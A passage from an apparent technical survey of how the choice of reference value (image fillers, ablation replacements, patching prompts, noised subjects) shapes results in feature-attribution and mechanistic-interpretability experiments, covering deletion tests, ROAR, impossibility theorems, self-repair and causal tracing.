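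The deletion rankings changed substantially with the filler, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing the right one. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but that alone doesn't make insertion the better test. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still reasonably similar to them.

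The filler may matter less for insertion because that test starts from an image made entirely of filler, so it mostly rewards methods that get the network back to something recognisable in a few steps. Doing this well has little to do with whether the attribution describes the network's behaviour on the original photograph. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion for this reason, and noted that insertion also favours attributions spread widely over the image, though the paper's own method does best on deletion. Picard and colleagues found that on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion was less stable than before.

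Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give an example with three methods. When they deleted the most influential parts first, integrated gradients ranked first when they filled the gaps with content from random training images and last when they used an image generator. When they deleted the least influential parts first, where a slow fall in the model's output is good, both results reversed.

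They also deleted parts of the image at random, rather than by attribution, to see what affects the curve. The choice of filler mattered most, with a typical spread of 0.188 in the score, against 0.074 for the number of parts and 0.055 for the choice of model. Two ResNet50s with different training responded very differently to flat patches of average colour, and the one with the more elaborate training still recognised heavily covered objects. The same patch can therefore be close to "missing" for one network and a serious disturbance for another.

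Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting the most-influential-first score from the least-influential-first score. A harsh filler lowers both curves, so subtracting should cancel much of its effect. In their tests, the rankings of attribution methods agreed across 40 ways of removing image content. Picard and colleagues tried the same combined score with 12 attribution methods and 10 fillers, and the rankings still depended on the filler. Picard and colleagues think the earlier tests lacked fillers that remove a lot of information.

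Møller and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score for three methods on one classifier:

| Filler | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods keep the same order with every filler, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from about 0.2 to 0.06 with blur. But Møller and colleagues developed Ra-NEM themselves and trained it to maximise this kind of score with these same three fillers. The table shows that a large advantage can persist when the filler changes. It provides little evidence about methods with closer scores, which is the usual situation when someone needs a benchmark.

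*From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this freedom as a security problem and shows that innocent-looking changes to a test's settings can greatly change its outcome. It recommends ranking methods across many settings. This makes cherry-picking harder, but someone still has to decide which settings to include.

### A sign error in the linear case

Picard and colleagues also try to prove that the best attribution method depends on the filler, even for a linear model. Their result for a filler of zero is correct. Deleting feature *i* lowers the output by *wᵢxᵢ*, so the best order starts with the largest *wᵢxᵢ*. Input times gradient, integrated gradients from zero, RISE (which averages the output over random masks) and occlusion (which covers one feature at a time) all produce this order.

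Their second result concerns a "deletion" that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. They conclude that the best methods are saliency, which uses the slope alone, and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. In a linear model, both rank features by *wᵢ*, largest first.

The proof does not support this. The noise averages +½, so adding it to feature *i* raises the expected output by *wᵢ*/2. To keep the curve as low as possible, the test should start with the smallest coefficient. In the two-variable model, starting with *b* gives expected outputs of 5, 5.5 and 6.5, while starting with *a* gives 5, 6 and 6.5. Saliency would rank *a* first because its coefficient is 2, which gives the worse order.

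The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order now depends only on the coefficients, not on *wᵢxᵢ*. But the proposition does not describe the uniform-noise filler used in the experiments, which *replaces* a pixel with a random value between 0 and 1. For a linear model, this is the same on average as replacing the pixel with ½, so the matching attribution uses ½ as its reference.

### Removing information without making the image strange

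Picard and colleagues say a good filler should remove the information in the deleted region without making the image out-of-distribution. They measure removal by how far the network's logits fall. To measure how out-of-distribution the altered image is, they compute the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image.

None of the existing fillers did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. With most of the fillers tested, the network made confident predictions even on images that were entirely filler, so a filler that looks blank to a person isn't necessarily neutral for the network. The measure of information removal is rough, though, because all the logits can fall together without changing the prediction.

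A realistic filler can put back the information that the test deleted. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The attribution correctly highlights the snow, the test deletes it, and an image generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The prediction does not change, so a correct attribution gets a bad score. If the test deletes the dog instead, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues conclude that the filler should be independent of the image but specific to the network, because networks differ in what they treat as empty.

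They build such a filler with feature visualisation, a technique that searches for an image producing a chosen response inside a network. Here the chosen response is zero activity just before the last layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\left\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\right\|^2$$

Here *f_ℓ* is the network up to that layer. The image is a sum of waves, which the inverse Fourier transform 𝓕⁻¹ turns into pixels. The search keeps the strength *r* of each wave at its average for natural images and adjusts only the phases *φ*, which determine how the waves line up. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives nothing from the image, and the logits are just that layer's built-in constants. The resulting images differed greatly among the nine networks tested.

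By their two measures, this filler gives a better trade-off than the existing ones. Some of the improvement is almost guaranteed, because the search reduces the same internal activity that determines the logits. They also note that zero activity limits the strangeness score. The search may not find the best image, and an image that is half photograph and half filler could still be unfamiliar to the model. The new filler is a more principled choice than black or grey, but they do not show that it makes deletion rankings more reliable. For now, it adds another ranking to the existing ones, which already differ from each other.

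### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar images by training new networks on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, and then trains a network from scratch. If the new network does badly, the removed pixels probably contained useful information. They trained five networks for every combination of attribution method and share of pixels removed, on three collections of photographs.

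Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information. They deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

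On photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by any of three popular methods (plain slopes, integrated gradients with a black reference, and guided backpropagation) did *less* damage than removing pixels at random. All three had appeared to work before retraining. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random.

But ROAR retrains the network after removing features, and the retrained network may use different features from the original. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that uses one of two highly correlated features and ignores the other. An accurate attribution gives all the credit to the first. When ROAR removes that feature, the new network learns to use the second and accuracy barely changes, so the accurate attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden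 drop in accuracy when the last redundant feature is removed. This can reveal that several features were redundant, but not which one the original network used. ROAR measures where the data contains information, so it is better suited to evaluating attributions meant to be true to the data than those meant to be true to the model.

The filler also causes problems after retraining. If every deleted pixel has the same colour, the new network can detect the shape of the deleted region, and a bird-shaped region is good evidence that the picture shows a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a classifier on the shapes alone and found that they carried almost as much information about the class as the altered pictures did. The paper proposes ROAD, which makes the deleted region harder to detect by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours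 and adding noise.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further bias that ROAD does not remove. They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs in two ways, without using any information about a network. A retrained network reached 70.99% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28.15% when they formed a single random rectangle, because scattered pixels are easier to reconstruct from their neighbours than a solid block.

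Attributions that form solid patches therefore have an advantage. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the network, but when Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, the average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' success may come from the shape of the deleted region. Shape doesn't explain why integrated gradients did worse than random pixels, which are about as scattered as possible.

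*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the switch to a different network by training the network from the start on images that each have one patch missing. The test then removes one patch at a time and checks whether the patches with the highest attributions cause the largest drops. Because the network was trained on such images, missing patches are not new to it, and their positions reveal nothing about the class. Integrated gradients, which did badly under ROAR, can beat several kinds of other attribution methods here. This is probably the fairest of these tests, but it applies only to networks trained in this way, and removing one patch at a time can miss information that appears in two places.

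### What no reference can tell you

Even a perfect deletion test would not remove a more basic limit on what we can learn from an attribution. People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and a hospital asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions, whatever the reference.

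The theorems cover methods that are complete (their attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the reference) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have both properties.

One variable is enough to see the difficulty. Take an input of 2 and a reference of 0:

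| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(*x*, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| max(0, *x* − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| min(2*x*, 3 − *x*) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the whole difference in output, which is 1 for all three models, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart. Moving the reference to 1 would separate these three, with attributions of 0, 1 and −1. But it is easy to draw three other models that all get the same attribution with this reference, because a model can always bend somewhere between the reference and the neighbourhood of the input.

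Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, and some model has both. The reference must have some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of models must be rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Any rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour from the attribution alone then satisfies

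$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin flip already reaches the limit, with 50% on both.

These are worst-case guarantees, and attributions may work better on trained networks than on models built to make them fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether attributions predicted which way the output would change, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing. Plain slopes and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close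 to random.

The theorems rule out treating a positive attribution as proof that increasing a feature will raise the output, or a zero as proof that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made the second inference when they concluded that clinical-trial eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patient survival. Attributions can still be used to divide up the difference from a stated reference. The theorems don't apply when the model is known to be linear, and a slope still correctly describes the effect of a small enough change.

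For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature changed and looking at the outputs. This takes more computation, and the user must specify the exact change of interest. A deletion test with a grey filler measures the network's response directly in this way. It can show which attribution best predicts the response to grey patches, but whether grey patches are the right comparison depends on what the user wants to know.

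## What should replace an internal activation that is switched off?

Switching off part of a network raises much the same problem as deleting pixels from the input. Later layers still take in numbers from that part, so the researcher has to choose a value to put there.

Let *A* be the part in question, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. *A*(*x*) is its activation on input *x*, and *M_A*(*x*, *a*) is the model's output on *x* when the researcher overwrites that activation with *a*. The effect of the ablation is the gap between this output and the normal one, *M*(*x*). Researchers mostly choose *a* in one of six ways:

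| Replacement | Value of *a* | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens when the part adds nothing |
| Dataset mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Whether the part's value needs to vary between inputs |
| Added noise | $A(x)+\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$ | How exact the part's value needs to be |
| Resampled | $A(X')$, averaging the effect over many $X'$ | What happens when the part responds to some other input |
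| Matched counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | Whether the part handles one chosen difference between two inputs |
| Optimal constant | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a), M(X))$ | How well the model can do with no information from the part |

*X*′ is a random input from the dataset, π(*x*) is a hand-edited version of *x*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the output moves from the full model's.

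In a transformer, each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so setting that output to zero is the same as deleting the part. But the later layers adapted during training to what the part usually adds, and zero may be far from that, as it was for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

Noise and counterfactual values keep some information about *x*, because a little noise leaves *A*(*x*) mostly readable and a counterfactual prompt usually shares most of its words with the original. The other four replacements keep no information about *x*, so any difference between their effects comes from disturbance.

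### Averaging activations and averaging effects

The dataset mean and the resampled value both use activations from other inputs, so they can look interchangeable. But mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model, while resample ablation runs the model with each replacement and then averages the effects. Unless the later layers respond linearly, these generally give different results:

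$$M_A\big(x,\ \mathbb{E}[A(X')]\big)\ \neq\ \mathbb{E}\big[M_A(x, A(X'))\big]$$

Two tiny models show how much they can differ. In each model, the part takes two values equally often. The table gives the average squared error compared with the full model's output.

| Part's values | Model's output | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 11 | *a* | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
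| −1 or 1 | *a*² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, the mean is 10, which is always off by 1. A resampled value is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the mean. In the second model, the output is always 1 regardless of the part's sign, and resampling correctly leaves it unchanged. Mean ablation sets the part to 0, a value it never takes, which changes the output to 0. Someone using mean ablation would wrongly conclude that the model depends on information from this part.

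### What a matched prompt can find

Activation patching replaces an activation with a counterfactual value, which is the value it takes when the model runs on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The researcher copies one activation from the Biden run into the Merkel run. If the logit for *Germany* falls and the logit for *America* rises, that activation carries information about which politician the prompt names. Repeating this for every activation shows where the model carries that information.

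The map leaves out parts that handle politicians in general. A part that represents "this person leads a country" or "the answer should be a country" has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so swapping in its activation from the other prompt changes almost nothing, even though the model may be unable to answer without that part. Zero ablation could find such a part, but it would also find parts that the model needs to read any English sentence.

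The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a prompt about the Louvre to find where the model handles the landmark, and an Italian translation to find where it handles the language. They recommend small changes for exploring a model. To confirm that a set of parts explains a behaviour, they recommend prompts that vary everything the explanation covers.

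This works only if someone can write a suitable second prompt. Li and Janson point out that for many behaviours there is no obvious way to remove the relevant information and keep the rest of the sentence. (Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, avoids the problem by adding noise to the question.)

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm on average, which doesn't require a second prompt. They prove that no replacement chosen without information about the input does less harm on average. A random replacement can't do better because it amounts to choosing among constants at random, and the average harm of those constants can't be lower than the harm of the best one.

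The name task for GPT-2-small, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with *John*. The table compares the optimal constant with the older methods for attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the other main kind of part in a transformer layer). The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the parts matches the ranking from counterfactual prompts with different names.

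| Replacement | Optimal constant's effect as a share of this one (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Even when the mean is the replacement, at least two-thirds of the median part's measured importance comes from disturbance rather than lost information. With resampling, the share is more than four-fifths. Resampling uses only values that the part does produce, but a normal activation for a sentence about Alice can still cause errors in the later layers when the rest of the network is processing a sentence about John.

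The replacement also changes which circuits researchers find. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still behaves normally. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections for the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less error than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation, and 88% less than under resampling.

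Other researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under the older replacements, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error than the handmade one, which makes the handmade circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. The pattern was similar for a task about dates, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18". The reductions in error were 70–84% under the older replacements and 42% under optimal ablation.

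One weakness is that finding the constants involves a small amount of training. Li and Janson fit a constant for each part while they search for the circuit, using only sentences of one type. The constants can therefore supply whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A low error shows that the circuit works when combined with these constants, which may themselves contribute to the low error.

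### What came after optimal ablation

The optimal constant has not become standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but still uses it for its main experiments, and repeats them with the mean as a check.

Replacing activations with zeros or with their means can give very different results in practice. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, went through GPT-2-small part by part and permanently removed each part whose ablation barely changed the predictions. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, they could remove only about 20% of the model with zeros before accuracy collapsed. With means, they removed 33% and kept perfect accuracy, leaving only two of the 144 attention heads. They did not remove any feed-forward blocks in that run.

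When a mean replaces a head's output, the smaller model keeps adding that fixed vector, which preserves the constant part of what the head did. This also affects which heads seem necessary. On the name task, the smaller models were 100% accurate with only 57% of the heads in the handmade circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contributed little, and that a mean could stand in for others.

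*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Li and Janson, who use the least harmful replacement. It splits a model's weights into small components and requires the output to stay the same when the supposedly unimportant ones are turned down by any amount, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and also searches for the most harmful one. This is a sensible test of a claim that a component doesn't matter. The least harmful replacement gives a lower estimate of a component's importance, so a small effect under that replacement is weak evidence that the model ignores the component.

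Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that a standard replacement can even strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is *a*(*x*) on one statement and *a*(*x*′) on its partner, they describe any replacement value *v* by its dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

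The dose is 1 at the neuron's own value, −1 at the partner's value and 0 halfway between, where the neuron favours neither answer. Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The halfway value is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −4, and the later layers receive a "false" signal four times as strong as the real one. If the dataset mean is 4.2, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.2, which is close to neutral. But for another pair with activations of 4.1 and 3.9, the same mean gives a dose of 2, which doubles the "true" signal. The average effect over all pairs does not show this difference.

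### Controls of the same size

A researcher can measure how much harm an equally large but meaningless change does in the same place, instead of looking for a gentler replacement. Kousar and Zia (2026) made this measurement in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* for a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence and carry information forward in a running state.

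Replacing a block's output *x* with its mean is the same as adding the difference, Δ = *x̄* − *x*. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order:

$$\text{ablation: } x + \Delta = \bar{x}, \qquad \text{control: } x + \Pi\Delta$$

Π is a fixed shuffle of the entries, so the two changes have the same size and are applied at the same point. Kousar and Zia averaged over ten shuffles per block and tested each version on 50,000 photographs.

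In MambaVision-T, the smallest model, ranking blocks by how much ablation lowers accuracy, as a standard analysis does to find the most important ones, seems to show where the network is fragile but little about what the blocks compute. Ablating the first attention block of its stage did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the shuffled changes lowered it by 1.29 points in the same block. Across all 12 blocks, ablation and this control differed by an average of only 0.016 points, and the blocks where ablation did the most harm were mostly the ones where the shuffled changes did too.

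The control can detect a real difference. In two attention-only classifiers, ablating a block did up to 4.2 points (DeiT-Small) and 1.0 point (Swin-T) more damage than its control. But ablating a single block does much less damage in MambaVision-T (0.34 points on average, against 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T), which leaves less room for a difference. When Kousar and Zia scaled the differences by the damage, MambaVision-T scored 0.20, about the same as Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91.

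The control and the ablation could lower accuracy equally for different reasons, because the control keeps the block's own output and adds a scrambled signal to it, whereas ablation removes the output. Shuffling can also be unusually harsh, because it moves large numbers into positions that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the control lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the ablation by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the test on MambaVision-T with a control that flips the signs of random entries without moving them, and the results hardly changed.

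They also found that the mean has to come from the right data. When they ran the model on larger images, ablation was on average 0.23 points worse than the control. The difference disappeared when they reused the means from the smaller images.

Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered performance by 20.58 points, almost seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each block separately. A matching set of shuffled changes lowered it by only 7.81 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for every block in a stage so that the changes could add up. The blocks clearly contribute to performance, but the network still performs well when any single block is removed.

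### When later layers compensate

Language models compensate for a disabled layer in a similar way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 prompts about facts. They first measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's chosen token by applying the final scoring step to that layer's output alone. Then they replaced the layer's output with activations from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

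For most prompts and layers, the leading token's logit fell by less than the removed layer's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least as large, because later layers may also rely on the missing output. However, when one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit did so less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer that contributes 4 points to the logit would appear to contribute only 1.2.

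This is self-repair. Earlier researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, caused it, but this model was trained without dropout.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) compares self-repair to an experiment on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song area of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same area recover. In both cases, the effect depends on the damaged part and on how the rest of the system responds. (A language model doesn't need time to recover, because the later layers compensate within the same run.)

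Self-repair can almost completely hide how important a part is. In GPT-2-small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing all three changed the logit gap between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the backups along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

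The backups are even harder to find than the name movers, because removing a backup from the intact model may change nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless part in every measurement of that part made on the intact model. They therefore start from a damaged model. They remove the name movers, measure how much each remaining head now matters, and subtract how much it mattered before the removal.

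The resulting ranking placed a backup above a head of another kind 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. Removing three other heads, whose removal caused similar damage, gave only about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method therefore requires knowing the main heads in advance.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair doesn't require anything to switch on. In their view, some later parts always push against an earlier part, and removing the earlier part releases the pressure. They varied the dose to the one or two neurons that carry more than half of a model's true-or-false verdict, and measured how much each later part *r* then supported the right answer. The results were close to a straight line:

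$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later parts in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The effect of one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B on the right answer went from −5.7 to +8.7 logits as the dose changed. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at the doses in between fairly well.

This account is compatible with dormant backups. If a part has own = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes 0 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and 2 when the dose falls to 0. To a researcher who measures only the intact and ablated models, the part would appear to switch on, although it follows the same fixed rule at every dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule mainly on a single task with a one-word answer. They also chose parts linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the rule may not explain self-repair in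 general.

Whichever account is right, a part may have a small ablation effect because it has a good substitute, even if it does a lot in the intact model.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part, even without self-repair. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified network in which each part adds a number to a total and the sign of the total determines the network's answer.

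Patching in an activation from another input can suggest that a part controls a model's decision, even when setting the activation to zero suggests that the model can do without that part. For example, a model might add the contributions of two parts. On input A each contributes 1, so the total is 2 and the answer is "yes". On input B each contributes −½, so the total is −1 and the answer is "no". Replacing either part's −½ on B with its value from A makes the total ½ and flips the answer to "yes". Replacing it with 0 makes the total −½, so the answer stays "no".

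In general, if a part contributes α(*x*) with weight β, the two operations change the total on B by

$$\text{patching: } \beta\,[\alpha(x_A) - \alpha(x_B)], \qquad \text{ablation: } \beta\,[0 - \alpha(x_B)]$$

Patching measures how much the part's value differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures how large its value is on one of them. In this simplified network, they are the same subtraction with different references. Ablation can also show an effect where patching shows none. If a part contributes 3 on both inputs, like the part that handles politicians in general, patching it changes nothing, but deleting it lowers the total by 3.

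The theorem assumes that removing one part leaves the others unchanged, which is often false in real transformers. Khemais tested small trained transformers and found that the simplified model predicted their behaviour less well when their parts interacted more strongly. The first 14 tests seemed to show a clear cut-off between cases where the simplified model worked and cases where it failed, but the cut-off disappeared in another 25 tests.

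*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that ablation and patching gave different results in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For one attention head, ablation had its largest effect at layer 0 and patching at layer 6, so a researcher would focus on a different layer depending on the method used.

Patching can also give different results depending on its direction. A researcher can copy a corrupted activation into a clean run and see what breaks (noising), or copy a clean activation into a corrupted run and see what recovers (denoising). Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an example in which two parts feed into a third. If the third needs only one of them, corrupting one does no harm because the other still works, but restoring one recovers the answer. If it needs both, corrupting one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not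 recover it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn this into an equation. Write *Y* for the output with two subscripts, the first for the rest of the network and the second for the patched part, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Then

$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10}}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y_{01} - Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising}} + \underbrace{\big(Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}\big)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

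The interaction term shows how much the part's effect depends on the state of everything else. When either part alone is enough to produce the answer, noising gives 0, denoising gives 1 and the interaction is −1. When both are needed, noising gives 1, denoising gives 0 and the interaction is +1. Negative interaction explains why noising misses the backup heads in GPT-2-small. Denoising instead misses heads that matter only when other heads are also working.

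Because the parts interact, it is also unsafe to add up their individual scores. In GPT-2-small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads with activations from sentences with different names. This reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the handmade circuit reduced it by about 4.7, so also replacing the other 118 heads made the reduction smaller.

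The size of the interaction depends partly on how different the two prompts are. For prompts that differ in a single word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of GPT-2-small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used entirely new ones. In the larger GPT-2-medium, it fell to 0.15. The two methods therefore agree more when the prompts are closely matched, but less changes between such prompts, so the experiment misses more of the parts of the model needed for both.

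## Does noising a question show where a fact is stored?

Many claims about where language models store facts rest on causal tracing, a form of denoising. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used it to study how a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with *Seattle*. Their reference is the same prompt with random noise added to the landmark's name.

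### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the landmark. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The third run uses the same noised prompt, but the researcher restores the clean activation *h* at one layer and one token, and the later layers continue from there.

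If *o* is the correct answer and an asterisk marks the noised prompt, then

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the answer's probability, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one clean activation raises it again. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for nearly the same prompt. The probability of *Seattle* is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, its indirect effect would be 0.399.

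Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completes correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss, and this effect in the middle of the network was a new finding. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also worked well, as expected so close to the model's output.

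To see which component was responsible, they restored feed-forward blocks and attention separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single block did almost nothing. *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that such a result cannot identify a single layer that holds the fact.

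Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and output what the model remembers about it, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt. They then tried to change a fact directly. Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* in one block as a memory that turns a key *k* (the subject) into a value *v* (its properties). It solves

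$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

*K* and *V* are the keys and values already in the memory, *k*\* stands for the Space Needle, and *v*\* is an output that makes the model answer *Paris*. On average, edits generalized best to other wordings when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

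### What a clean activation carries with it

A clean activation from layer 15 already reflects the computation in all earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back but restoring the head's output alone does not, even though the circuit needs both.

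Restoration therefore tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to bring the answer back, given that everything before it ran on the clean prompt. A feed-forward block with a large indirect effect may have retrieved the fact from its own weights or passed on something earlier layers had retrieved. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by holding the feed-forward blocks at their noised values while restoring activations. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. This is good evidence that the blocks in between are necessary, though they could be converting information as well as retrieving it.

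### Noise or another landmark

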